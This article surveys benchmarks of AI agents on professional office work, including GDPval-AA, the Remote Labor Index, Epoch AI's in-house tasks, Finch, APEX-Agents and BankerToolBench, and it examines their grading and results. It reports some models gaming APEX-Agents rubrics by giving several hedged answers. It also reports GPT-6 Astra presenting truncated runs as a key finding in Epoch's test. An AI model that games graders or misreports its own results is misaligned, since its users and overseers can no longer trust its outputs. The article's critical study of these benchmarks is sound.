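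Every agent does the 220 released tasks once in the same harness, with web search, code execution and a limit of 250 turns, where a turn is one message and its tool calls. To compare two agents' files for the same task, Artificial Analysis picks one judge from a panel of three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the task, the reference files and both submissions, in random order and without the agents' names. Office documents are converted to text and images, so how well the judge can assess a workbook's calculations depends on what the conversion preserves.

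The verdicts determine a rating like that of a chess player. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with rating R₁ should beat one with rating R₂ with this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. A tie counts as half a win for each side, and the calculation also accounts for differences in quality between the judges.

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The three are practically level, because each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points and a nine-point lead corresponds to winning 51% of comparisons. None of the top 15 entries is an OpenAI model, although Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second on its overall index (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Either GPT-6.2 Astra does worse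 on these tasks or Artificial Analysis had not yet added it to this ranking.

Anthropic has nine of the top 15 entries, and one of the three judges is an Anthropic model. Favouritism by that judge could have helped, but it can't explain the whole ranking. Meta and Kimi hold second and third place without a judge on the panel, while OpenAI has a judge but no entry in the top 15. The panel is also an improvement on the first version, in which Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. GPT-5.2 led that version with a score of 1428.

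Ratings from different versions are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis has changed the scale. Version 2, from June 2026, set human performance at 1000. Version 2.1 instead sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, so a rating of 1866 does not show how far an agent is ahead of a professional. According to Blockchain News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions*, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, had already objected that version 2 used AI models to judge other AI models on public questions and that its human rating was unclear. Public questions are a problem because developers can train their models on them, deliberately or not.

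GDPval-AA once made up 20% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, more than any other test, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. The company removed it from the index in version 5.0. The index's main test of office work is now AA-Briefcase, which combines pairwise comparisons with a rubric.

### Why a preferred file may not be usable

If both files contain a serious error, one still wins or they tie. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis doesn't account for the possibility that the professional's file is poor. Some errors are also hard to spot in an hour or two, such as a formula that refers to the wrong cell in a large workbook.

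To find out how bad the losing files were, OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5's deliverables from tasks it had lost. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", which covers work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. Another 26% or so were "bad", meaning not fit for use. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In 23% of cases, the new expert disagreed with the first and thought GPT-5's file was better than the professional's.

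A file can therefore lose the comparison and still be usable. GPT-5's win rate was 39%, and about 71% of the ratings for its losing files were at least acceptable. If all its other files were usable, about 82% of its work was usable. That assumption is untested because the experts in this study rated only losing files, so a winning file with a dangerous error would have counted as a success. Standards also differ between fields. In BankerToolBench, bankers rated no agent's output as ready to send to a client.

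The difference between preferred and usable also affects OpenAI's estimate of how much time agents save. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional, who needed 404 minutes per task on average. In practice somebody has to review the file, which took experts 109 minutes, and redo the work if the file isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as follows, where w is the win rate:

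expected time = agent's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

For GPT-5, this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The professional would work only 1.12 times as fast with the agent as without it. With GPT-4o, the work would take longer than without an agent.

This formula treats every file that doesn't win as useless. If the professional instead accepted 82% of the files, the expected time would fall to about 186 minutes, less than half the original. On the other hand, the formula assumes that the reviewer catches every bad file, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong dose in a care plan, which could outweigh many saved hours.

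GDPval also leaves out clarification and feedback. The agent gets one complete request and makes one submission, so it cannot ask what the client meant or revise its work in response to comments. In a separate experiment, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may be better at this, but the standard GDPval tasks would not show it, because experts rated 89% of the released requests as well specified.

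OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits. It calls GDPval an early step and says most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down. The benchmark excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. OpenAI plans to add tasks with more interaction and ambiguity.

The cost of expert grading is harder to overcome. Each comparison takes more than an hour, so the 1,980 comparisons for one model take about 2,000 hours of expert time, roughly a year's work for one person. Every new model requires the same effort, and a different group of experts may have different tastes. OpenAI still recommends expert grading over its automated grader, but few outside researchers could afford to hire experts to check OpenAI's figures.

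## Judged by the person who ordered the work: Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's staff tasks

In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects released in October 2025 by the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, graders take the client's place and decide whether to accept the work and pay for it. This is a different judgment from that of an expert who compares two files and only has to decide which is better. Epoch AI has run a smaller test with tasks from its own office, and it holds the AI's work to the standard it sets for employees.

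### Projects from a freelance marketplace

Most of the projects come from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 of these freelancers and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. The freelancers supplied 550 projects. After several rounds of review and some additions from elsewhere, the benchmark had 240 projects, of which only 10 are public.

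Each project has a written brief, input files and the deliverable the professional made. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis.

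In one project, a client wants a new version of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of the rectangular one. The freelancer receives a photo and a table of measurements, and must return a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team or conversation with the client, as well as work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

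### Would a reasonable client accept it?

The graders are trained evaluators and subject experts, not the clients who ordered the original projects. They read the brief, look through the professional's deliverable and the agent's, and choose one of three verdicts on the agent's work:

- rejected: it satisfies the brief less well than the professional's or is much lower in quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it
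- accepted: it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it
- accepted and better: it also exceeds the professional's in overall quality

Three graders judge each deliverable and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they accept the agent's work.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. A rubric taken from the brief for the ring might list the marquise stone, the 3D model and the two colours of gold, but few people would think to add a criterion about the prongs that hold the stone before seeing them done badly. Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, produced a much better ring than earlier models, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital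 Labor Automation* still calls it unprofessional because the prongs have a crude, rounded shape.

None of the three verdicts quite fits a logo that is slightly worse than the professional's but that a client might still accept. The professionals score 100% by definition, because the benchmark compares the agents' files with theirs. A second freelancer with the same brief would probably score less, particularly if the first freelancers chose to sell their better work. An automation rate of 100% is therefore a higher bar than the work of a typical freelancer.

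A Remote Labor Index evaluation takes 11.4 minutes on average, while a GDPval comparison takes more than an hour. The shorter time is usually enough to recognise a bad file, but evaluators can more easily miss a hidden fault in one that looks good. To reduce this risk, Mazeika and colleagues checked every accepted deliverable again.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% in GDPval. The figure is this high mostly because graders rejected almost every file when the benchmark launched. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of files at random would agree on 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, of them. Individual graders probably accepted somewhat more than 2.5%, since a file that only one of the three accepted doesn't count towards the automation rate, so their agreement may well have been better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues expect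 agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

### Launch results and kinds of failure

Manus, a commercial agent, had the best result at launch, with an automation rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7%, ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. The best agent succeeded on six projects and the worst on two, so their order meant very little. Mazeika and colleagues also had graders compare agents' files in pairs, which can show progress among agents that fail nearly every project.

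The six projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 that professionals charged for the whole set. Their average price of $287 was above the median, but a few very expensive projects make up much of the total.

From about 400 evaluations, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults that graders described:

| Fault | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
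| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one deliverable can have several faults. In one glaring case, an agent delivered a video of eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and in another, a house looked different from one image to the next. Between 36% and 53% of deliverables were incomplete or had broken files, depending on how many had both faults. An agent could have found many of those problems by opening its own work. Poor quality is harder to fix because the agent first has to recognise it.

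The agents succeeded mostly on audio, image and text tasks, such as making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the music, creating logos and writing reports. They also did well at coding interactive charts.

### The increase in 2026

Progress looked slow for months. In Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026), an article from June, the best agent was still at 4.17%. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the benchmark at Scale AI, told the magazine that agents could do parts of a project but seldom the whole of it reliably, and that she didn't expect a rapid jump. The jump came within weeks:

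| Results published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| by June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported Fable 5's result as 16.1% in early July, slightly above the Center for AI Safety's current figure. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is probably too large to be due to chance, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

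Some of the increase comes from the harness. The agents tested in July ran in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were extended so that the agents could also click and type in ordinary programs. Each agent had a virtual computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent, the critic, opened the files and checked them against the brief, and the first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The published figures don't separate the effect of the new harness from that of the new models.

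The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per unit of text. Since the median project costs $200 from a professional, an agent that uses its whole budget may not save the client much. Mazeika and colleagues have a measure for the saving, which they call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest successful method for each project) / (total cost using only professionals)

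Suppose one project costs $200 and another $1,000, and an agent completes the cheaper one for $50 but fails the other. The automation rate is 50%, but the total cost falls only from $1,200 to $1,050, so autoflation is 12.5%.

In the Remote Labor Index, the agents' success rate stays flat or rises slightly with the time a professional needed, whereas in GDPval, win rates fell as tasks got longer. The mix of work probably explains the difference. Agents can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A long coding project may suit an agent better than a short job that depends on hearing or fast reactions.

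### An automated client

To save on human grading, the Center for AI Safety built an agentic judge, which opens both deliverables in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted its threshold so that it accepted about as many files from four earlier agents as people had. Then they used it on two newer models:

| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
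|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

If the judge graded all 240 projects, it accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 15. People therefore rejected at least 28 of the 43. The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so it can help track progress, but its automation rates are far too high.

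In one of GPT-5.5's projects, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering the image from its 3D model, which was crude and malformed. A grader has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to discover this. According to the Center for AI Safety, automated judges are bad at this, and agents are bad at the projects, because neither can yet operate professional software well.

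The new harness may also have contributed. Deliverables from the newer models had often already passed review by a critic, a language model that does much the same job as the judge, so the remaining faults were ones a model was likely to miss.

### Epoch AI's own work

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of general AI capability.

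The idea goes back to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which Anson Ho argued that people should regularly try AI on their actual tasks and judge the results themselves. The agents failed all of Ho's tasks. In October 2026, Epoch published a larger version with 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, divide them into five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Six models each received roughly the information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt per task and no human help.

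Epoch scored the work on a rubric of the points it would assess if an employee had done it. The standard for handing a task over to AI is 100%. The best models in the October test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say that Epoch would have rejected every deliverable or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easy criteria.

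In one of the research tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other language models. It set too low a limit on the length of their output, and in 22% of the runs the models reached the limit before giving an answer. GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would have noticed the missing answers, raised the limit and run the experiment again.

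An agent can earn credit on a deliverable like this for running the experiment, analysing the data and writing up the results. But the one mistake matters more than everything the agent did correctly, because a colleague who trusted the work would plan the full study around a false conclusion.

The failure on Epoch's design task was easier to see. Fable 5.1 had many of Epoch's charts to imitate, but it put so much information into its own chart that the result was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

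Epoch's overall verdict depends partly on how it chooses tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the remaining ones will always be tasks that AI fails. A count of the tasks Epoch has handed over to AI would be useful alongside the average score.

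### Clients and colleagues

A freelance client judges a one-off piece of work mostly by the brief, while a colleague also expects it to fit the office's style and be something later work can build on. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark, and concluded that the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do whole jobs. Epoch's tasks address part of that criticism, because the agent has to work out from documents and examples what its colleagues would want.

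The Remote Labor Index has more tasks, and an increase from 10 accepted projects to 38 across many kinds of work is clear evidence of progress. Epoch AI's 11 tasks all come from one research organisation, and a single task can move an agent's average by up to nine points. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects and the newer Fable 5.2 met Epoch's standard on none of its tasks, but these results can't be compared directly because the tasks and the standards for success differ.

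Taste influences any judgment about whether work is acceptable. Sehwag thinks it partly explains why graders sometimes preferred AI logos to professional ones, since polished images can sway people when the brief leaves room for opinion. Graders for the Remote Labor Index are told to think as a reasonable client would, and majority voting removes some of the remaining differences. Epoch has more reason to follow its own taste because its staff have to publish the charts, but another employer might accept work that Epoch would send back.

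Graders in the Remote Labor Index also know which file came from the professional, and Epoch's graders presumably knew they were looking at AI work. This may lead graders to search harder for faults if they expect an AI to fail, or to be too generous if they are impressed that it could make a 3D model at all. Blind grading would help, but graders in the Remote Labor Index also use the professional's file as an example of a successful project, so they need to know which file it is.

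The Remote Labor Index's verdicts don't show why work was rejected, so researchers had to sort graders' written comments to find the faults in the work. BankerToolBench combines a rubric with bankers' ratings of whether a file is ready to use.

A freelance client who dislikes the first version usually asks for changes, but agents in both tests submit their work only once, as in GDPval. The automation rate counts a ring that needs new prongs as a failure, just like an empty file, although the ring might need only another hour of work.

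## Finch and APEX-Agents: tasks set among a company's files

Finch and APEX-Agents put agents in a position similar to that of an employee whose manager wants an updated forecast. The employee first has to find the right version in a shared folder, often among several old ones, whereas a freelancer usually gets the files with the brief. Finch uses files from real organisations, mostly Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. APEX-Agents uses files from projects that professionals acted out for the benchmark.

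### Recovering tasks from Enron's archive

*FINCH* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of finance and accounting work. To build it, researchers searched about 500,000 Enron emails and 15,000 spreadsheet files for assignments an agent could repeat. The emails had become public during the investigations into Enron's collapse. The researchers also added material from other sources, such as the World Bank and the Canadian government.

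GPT-5 picked out emails that state a business goal and refer to an attached spreadsheet, and drafted a description of the work each one requested. One such email asks a colleague to "update the RAC rankings" (RAC was presumably Risk Assessment and Control, an Enron department). In the best cases, the thread contains both the initial file and the corrected one. An expert then turned the description into a clear instruction and checked that the corrected file had the requested change and no others. The agent receives the instruction and the initial file, and the corrected file serves as the reference solution.

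Such complete threads are rare. When files were missing, the experts found them elsewhere or made them. They also worked from spreadsheets that employees had saved in several versions. GPT-5 compared each version with the next and suggested what the employee had been doing, and the experts rejected cases where the changes were incidental. For the remaining assignments, they started with a finished report or financial model and wrote an instruction that would lead to it.

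The instructions are therefore often reconstructions, even where the files are real. Of the five people who wrote and reviewed the instructions, only two had a background in finance as well as computer science, and the other three were computer scientists.

The benchmark has 172 assignments, which Dong and colleagues call workflows. Each consists of one or more tasks, such as importing data, calculating figures or making a chart, and there are 384 tasks in total. The workflows involve 301 Excel files, which contain 1,710 individual sheets and 27 million cells. The work took over 700 hours, or about four hours per workflow.

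In one workflow, the agent must check a summary of staff numbers against the rosters of 39 departments, correct the miscounts, remove departments that no longer exist and add missing ones. The rosters differ slightly in layout, so a script that reads one correctly may misread the next. In a gas-pricing sheet from another workflow, a column's heading suggests that it measures daily exposure, but the formula below calculates the timing of payments over 55 days. An agent that reads only the heading will misuse the column in every later step.

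### Grading by people and by GPT-5-mini

Human graders open the input, the reference solution and the agent's file side by side and pass or fail the whole workflow. To pass, the agent must have done what the instruction asked without critical errors, omissions or unwanted changes. The graders accept a different layout or an equivalent formula, which the exact matching in *SpreadsheetBench 2* might reject.

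Dong and colleagues also built an automated judge with GPT-5-mini, a small model. If the agent had to edit a workbook, a program lists how the reference and the agent's file each differ from the input. The judge compares the two lists, with screenshots and an extract of the workbook for context. The judge can therefore grade a change of 50 cells in a workbook far too large for it to read in full. For a new workbook, the judge receives all the values and formulas.

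| Agent | Passed by people | Passed by the judge | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Pro | 38.4% | 41.9% | 82.1% | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 29.1% | 90.2% | 0.75 |

The judge's pass rates are only about four points too high, partly because some of its errors cancel out. For Claude, it passed 12 workflows that human graders had failed and failed 5 that they had passed. Those 12 make up about one in four of the Claude workflows the judge passed.

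The judge sometimes flagged formulas that an agent had replaced with typed numbers, which human graders had missed because the displayed values looked the same. Some workflows that people passed may therefore have the same fault as workbook B in the revenue example. In other cases, the judge penalised a harmless conversion from a formula to a number.

### More tasks, fewer passes

All the agents passed fewer than half of the workflows. GPT-5.1 Pro, which took 16.8 minutes per workflow on average, did much worse when a workflow combined many tasks:

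| Tasks in the workflow | Number of workflows | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 48.6% |
| 2 | 84 | 42.4% |
| 3 | 33 | 33.3% |
| 4 or more | 18 | 5.6% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that accumulate from step to step. That is probably part of the explanation, but the decline is slower at first than it would be if errors simply accumulated. If an agent had a 48.6% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, it would pass 23.6% of workflows with two tasks and 11.5% of those with three. The actual rates are much higher, perhaps because an agent that has understood a workbook tends to get several of its tasks right.

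The last row represents a single success in 18 attempts. Most of these workflows also require web search, which adds difficulty. In a separate test of 20 workflows with Claude Opus 4.6, the two with web search took 71 and 107 tool calls, while the others took between 6 and 25. The number of tasks alone was not clearly related to the number of calls.

Dong and colleagues looked for the first clear error in Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed workflows. Mistakes in working out formulas accounted for 35% of these errors, retrieving the wrong data for 25%, faulty code for 25%, and misunderstanding the assignment for only 10%. These results are for models from late 2025, so current agents would probably do considerably better.

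### Projects acted out by professionals

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) comes from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to create tests and training data for AI. The benchmark has 33 "worlds", each with the files and messages of an invented project in investment banking, management consulting or corporate law. Teams of professionals took roles such as partner and analyst, and one person played the client. Over five to ten days they planned the work, sent emails and produced spreadsheets, reports and slides. In one world, consultants develop a five-year expansion strategy for a company called PureLife Wellness.

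A world has 166 files on average, along with mail, chat, a calendar and office applications. In 22 of the 33 worlds, all the companies are fictional. The agent has no web search, so everything it needs must be in the world.

The professionals then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each field. One of the shorter tasks is to calculate the price-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company, by dividing its share price by its earnings per share. The request specifies the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from the annual accounts of a certain date, and most of the work is finding these two numbers.

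Experts estimated that the tasks take 1.8 hours on average. Other experts tried 96 of them and needed an average of 1.37 hours, compared with the 1.70 hours estimated for those tasks. The agent only has to reply with a message in 422 of the 480 tasks, and must create or edit a file in the other 58.

Each task has a rubric of 1 to 10 criteria, averaging about four. The criteria cover only essential requirements, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. The judge at launch was Gemini 3 Flash, which received one criterion at a time, along with the agent's answer and a log of changes to the files. To test the judge, experts independently graded 747 verdicts. The judge agreed with them on 98.5% (kappa of about 0.96), with 4 false alarms and 7 missed violations.

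The APEX-Agents judge does far better than Finch's, but the comparison is not quite fair. Finch's judge has to decide whether a whole workbook is acceptable, while the APEX-Agents judge might only have to check whether an answer contains the right ratio.

### From 24% to 84%

Vidgen and colleagues had every agent attempt each task eight times. These were the three best at launch:

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Average score |
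|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% |

Gemini 3 Flash failed 63.3% of the tasks on all eight attempts. If its successes had been spread evenly across the tasks, with a 24% chance of passing on each attempt, it would have passed about 89% of them at least once, so bad luck doesn't explain most of its failures. All three agents scored about five to seven points lower when the task required a file.

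By June 2026, the best pass rate on these tasks had risen to 49.6%, achieved by Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). In July, Mercor found that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (2026). The criteria only checked whether the right answer was present, so an agent unsure whether to use a mean or a median could report both and get full credit, while a banker would have to choose one.

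Mercor released a revised version in September with 240 of the tasks, 80 per field. A new judge gives no credit for a criterion when the agent hedges, and the instructions warn agents of this. Experts also checked that every task has a single correct answer. Where a request was ambiguous, they put the missing detail in an email or another file, where a company might record its own conventions. Many agents didn't look for it. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15% of runs, compared with 93.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

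The new judge detects hedged answers better but raises more false alarms. Its false-alarm rate on a test set was 8.0%, compared with 5.3% for a judge without the special instructions. If the 8.0% rate applied independently to every criterion, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would pass 72% of the time. The best agents now do better than that, so either the false alarms cluster in certain tasks or the test set contained unusually difficult cases.

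In September, Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised benchmark with a pass rate of 68.6%. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 84.2%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists the best results by field as 95.3% for consulting, 86.9% for banking and 76.7% for law. Clearer tasks raised scores overall, so the rise from 24.0% to 84.2% overstates the improvement in agents. The increase of almost 16 points between September and November is a real gain because both scores are from the same version.

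Agents are less reliable over repeated runs. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the best result for passing a task four times out of four, at 56.3%.

Qwen4 Max ranks first with 59.1% on Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, a separate implementation. Gemini 3.5 Flash is second, so the ranking evidently leaves out the newest Gemini models and doesn't contradict Mercor's 84.2%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 47.1%, close to the 49.6% Mercor measured in June. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of agents' tools that also uses these tasks, warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Mercor's because the reasoning effort and software versions differ.

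### Real files and invented ones

The main argument for using Enron's spreadsheets is that nobody designed them to test an AI. Their unclear headings and inconsistent layouts came from people doing their ordinary work. APEX-Agents includes duplicate files and half-finished projects on purpose, and Brand and Burnham say they can't tell how realistic these are. They add that the task writers used language models to make the tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of real work. Vidgen and colleagues confirm that contributors could see the outputs of leading agents while revising a task.

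Enron's files have been on the internet for two decades, so a model may have seen the corrected version of a spreadsheet in training. The low pass rates in 2025 suggest that this didn't help much, but such exposure would be a more serious concern if a new model did very well. The archive is also dated, with many files from around 2000. Email threads also seldom record everything the people involved had discussed in person.

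Invented projects avoid the problem at first, because no model can have already read about a made-up client. They also let the designers fix a task, as Mercor did when it added missing details to the emails, whereas nobody can ask an Enron manager from 2001 what a request meant.

This protection weakens once a benchmark is public. Mercor released all 480 original tasks with their rubrics and reference solutions. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* forbids training on the revised tasks, but anyone who accepts the conditions can download them. Mercor also sells training tasks written by the same network of professionals. A developer could buy these and improve its model's score without training on the benchmark's tasks, but the improvement might not extend to other kinds of work.

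### Are short rubrics enough?

*BankerToolBench* criticises the banking tasks in APEX-Agents as too small. They take a person 1.36 hours on average, only 17% require a file, and they are "typically" graded on fewer than three criteria. Bankers who looked at APEX-Agents and GDPval found the tasks oversimplified or artificial. They also thought unusable work could score highly because the rubrics were incomplete, and that the benchmarks left out essential parts of a junior banker's job.

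The critics work for Handshake AI, a competitor of Mercor, but their figures come from Mercor's own data. The average banking task has 2.93 criteria, but this doesn't show that most banking tasks have fewer than three. Across all three fields, 171 of the 480 tasks have one or two criteria.

Mercor's survey of professionals supports the broader criticism, since it found that investment banking analysts spent 23.5% of their core work time on financial modelling, more than on any other activity. A benchmark that mostly asks for a figure in a message doesn't test whether an agent can produce the workbook behind it. The revised version changed this only a little, as 25% of banking tasks now require a file and the average number of criteria is 2.95.

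A task with a short rubric can still be hard. To report a company's profit after several changes to a financial model, an agent may have to find the right file, change a number of assumptions and follow their effects through several sheets. A mistake at almost any step gives the wrong figure. A longer rubric could give credit for finding the file and labelling the result, so an agent could get a respectable score with a wrong answer. Short criteria with exact answers are also easier to grade, as the high agreement between the judge and the experts shows.

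But a correct figure, like the totals in workbook B, doesn't show whether a colleague could check or reuse the calculation. If a valuation model is going to a client, the grader has to open the workbook and check far more than three things.

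## BankerToolBench: investment-banking files graded on over 100 criteria

BankerToolBench, which Handshake AI released in April 2026, has an average of 150 criteria per task, compared with about three for a banking task in APEX-Agents. The criteria cover the results, the formulas behind them, the sources, the layout, and whether the numbers in a slide deck match those in the workbook.

Handshake AI recruits professionals to help train and test AI models. For *BankerToolBench*, it consulted 502 current and former investment bankers. Of these, 172 wrote and reviewed the tasks, and the others described their work in surveys or interviews.

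### From a request to a workbook

Junior investment bankers prepare the calculations and documents for mergers, share issues and large loans. Handshake AI surveyed bankers on how often they did each kind of work and how long it took, and chose BankerToolBench's 100 tasks to reflect the answers. Mergers and acquisitions account for 62 of them. Most tasks require an Excel file, and 36 also require a slide deck and a PDF. The tasks took bankers five hours on average, and the longest took 21.

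The agent gets a small data room, which is a folder of documents about a company or deal. It also gets tools that look up share prices, analysts' estimates and accounts for about 690 US companies and retrieve their SEC filings. It is not allowed to use the internet. Each task has a date in the past, and the tools return only what was known by then, so agents tested in different years work from the same information.

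In one task, a managing director is thinking of proposing that Raytheon, now called RTX, buy General Dynamics, another US defence company. The agent must build a workbook that shows whether the purchase would raise RTX's earnings per share (its profit divided by its number of shares). Bankers call a deal accretive if this figure rises and dilutive if it falls.

The request sets the main terms. RTX pays 20% more than General Dynamics' current share price, covers 60% of the cost with new shares, and borrows most of the rest. The combined company saves 10% of its selling and administrative costs, which bankers call synergies. The workbook also needs three drop-down menus, including one to switch between refinancing General Dynamics' debt and taking it on, and a table that shows how the result changes with the price and the percentage paid in stock.

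The agent has to look up the share prices and both companies' accounts. From these it calculates the cost of the purchase, the number of new shares and the amount of new debt. It then adds the two companies' profits and the synergies, subtracts interest and the other costs of the deal, and divides by the larger number of shares. These are the results of a banker and of an agent using GPT-5.4:

| | Banker | GPT-5.4 |
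|---|---|---|
| Combined profit ($ million) | 9,567.1 | 9,671.0 |
| Shares after the deal (million) | 1,722.2 | 1,708.0 |
| Earnings per share after the deal | $5.56 | $5.66 |
| RTX's earnings per share before it | $4.85 | $4.92 |
| Increase | 14.5% | 15.2% |

Both workbooks lead to the same conclusion, and a grader who checked only the last row might accept either, but the agent's workbook scored 54%. RTX's balance sheet was off by $1,802 million because the agent had left out outside shareholders' stake in RTX's subsidiaries. The agent had also typed in RTX's profit instead of calculating it from the lines above.

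### How bankers wrote the rubrics

Before writing any rubrics, committees of bankers reviewed finished files by agents and other bankers and noted what they thought was wrong. Different bankers found very different faults in the same file. A large workbook can go wrong in more ways than one reader is likely to check. One reader may follow the debt from year to year while another looks for missing sources. Handshake AI concluded that a short list of criteria would miss too many faults.

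The committees then struggled to agree on long lists, and similar tasks ended up with quite different rubrics. To make the rubrics more consistent, Handshake AI gave the writers drafts generated by a language model, targets for how much each category of criteria should count, and templates for common types of task. Every financial model of a leveraged buyout, a purchase funded mostly with debt, depends on a few values such as the company's debt and earnings, so a writer using the template only had to fill in the numbers. Because of the templates, the rubrics for the merger task and a valuation of Uber contain an identically worded criterion on formulas.

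Each task's author also completed the task and compared the result with a baseline agent's attempt before writing the rubric. The comparison shows the author which mistakes agents make, but it could also make the rubric focus too much on one agent's mistakes. Reviewers were supposed to check for that. A second banker reviewed the task until both bankers were satisfied, and two more had to approve it.

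Every rubric has criteria from six categories:

- technical correctness: the method, the formulas and the key figures
- client readiness: layout, names and colours
- instruction following: the files, assumptions and formats that the request specifies
- transparency: sources, and an explanation of the assumptions
- internal consistency: the same names and numbers in every sheet, slide and document
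- risk and compliance: warnings, downsides and legal disclaimers

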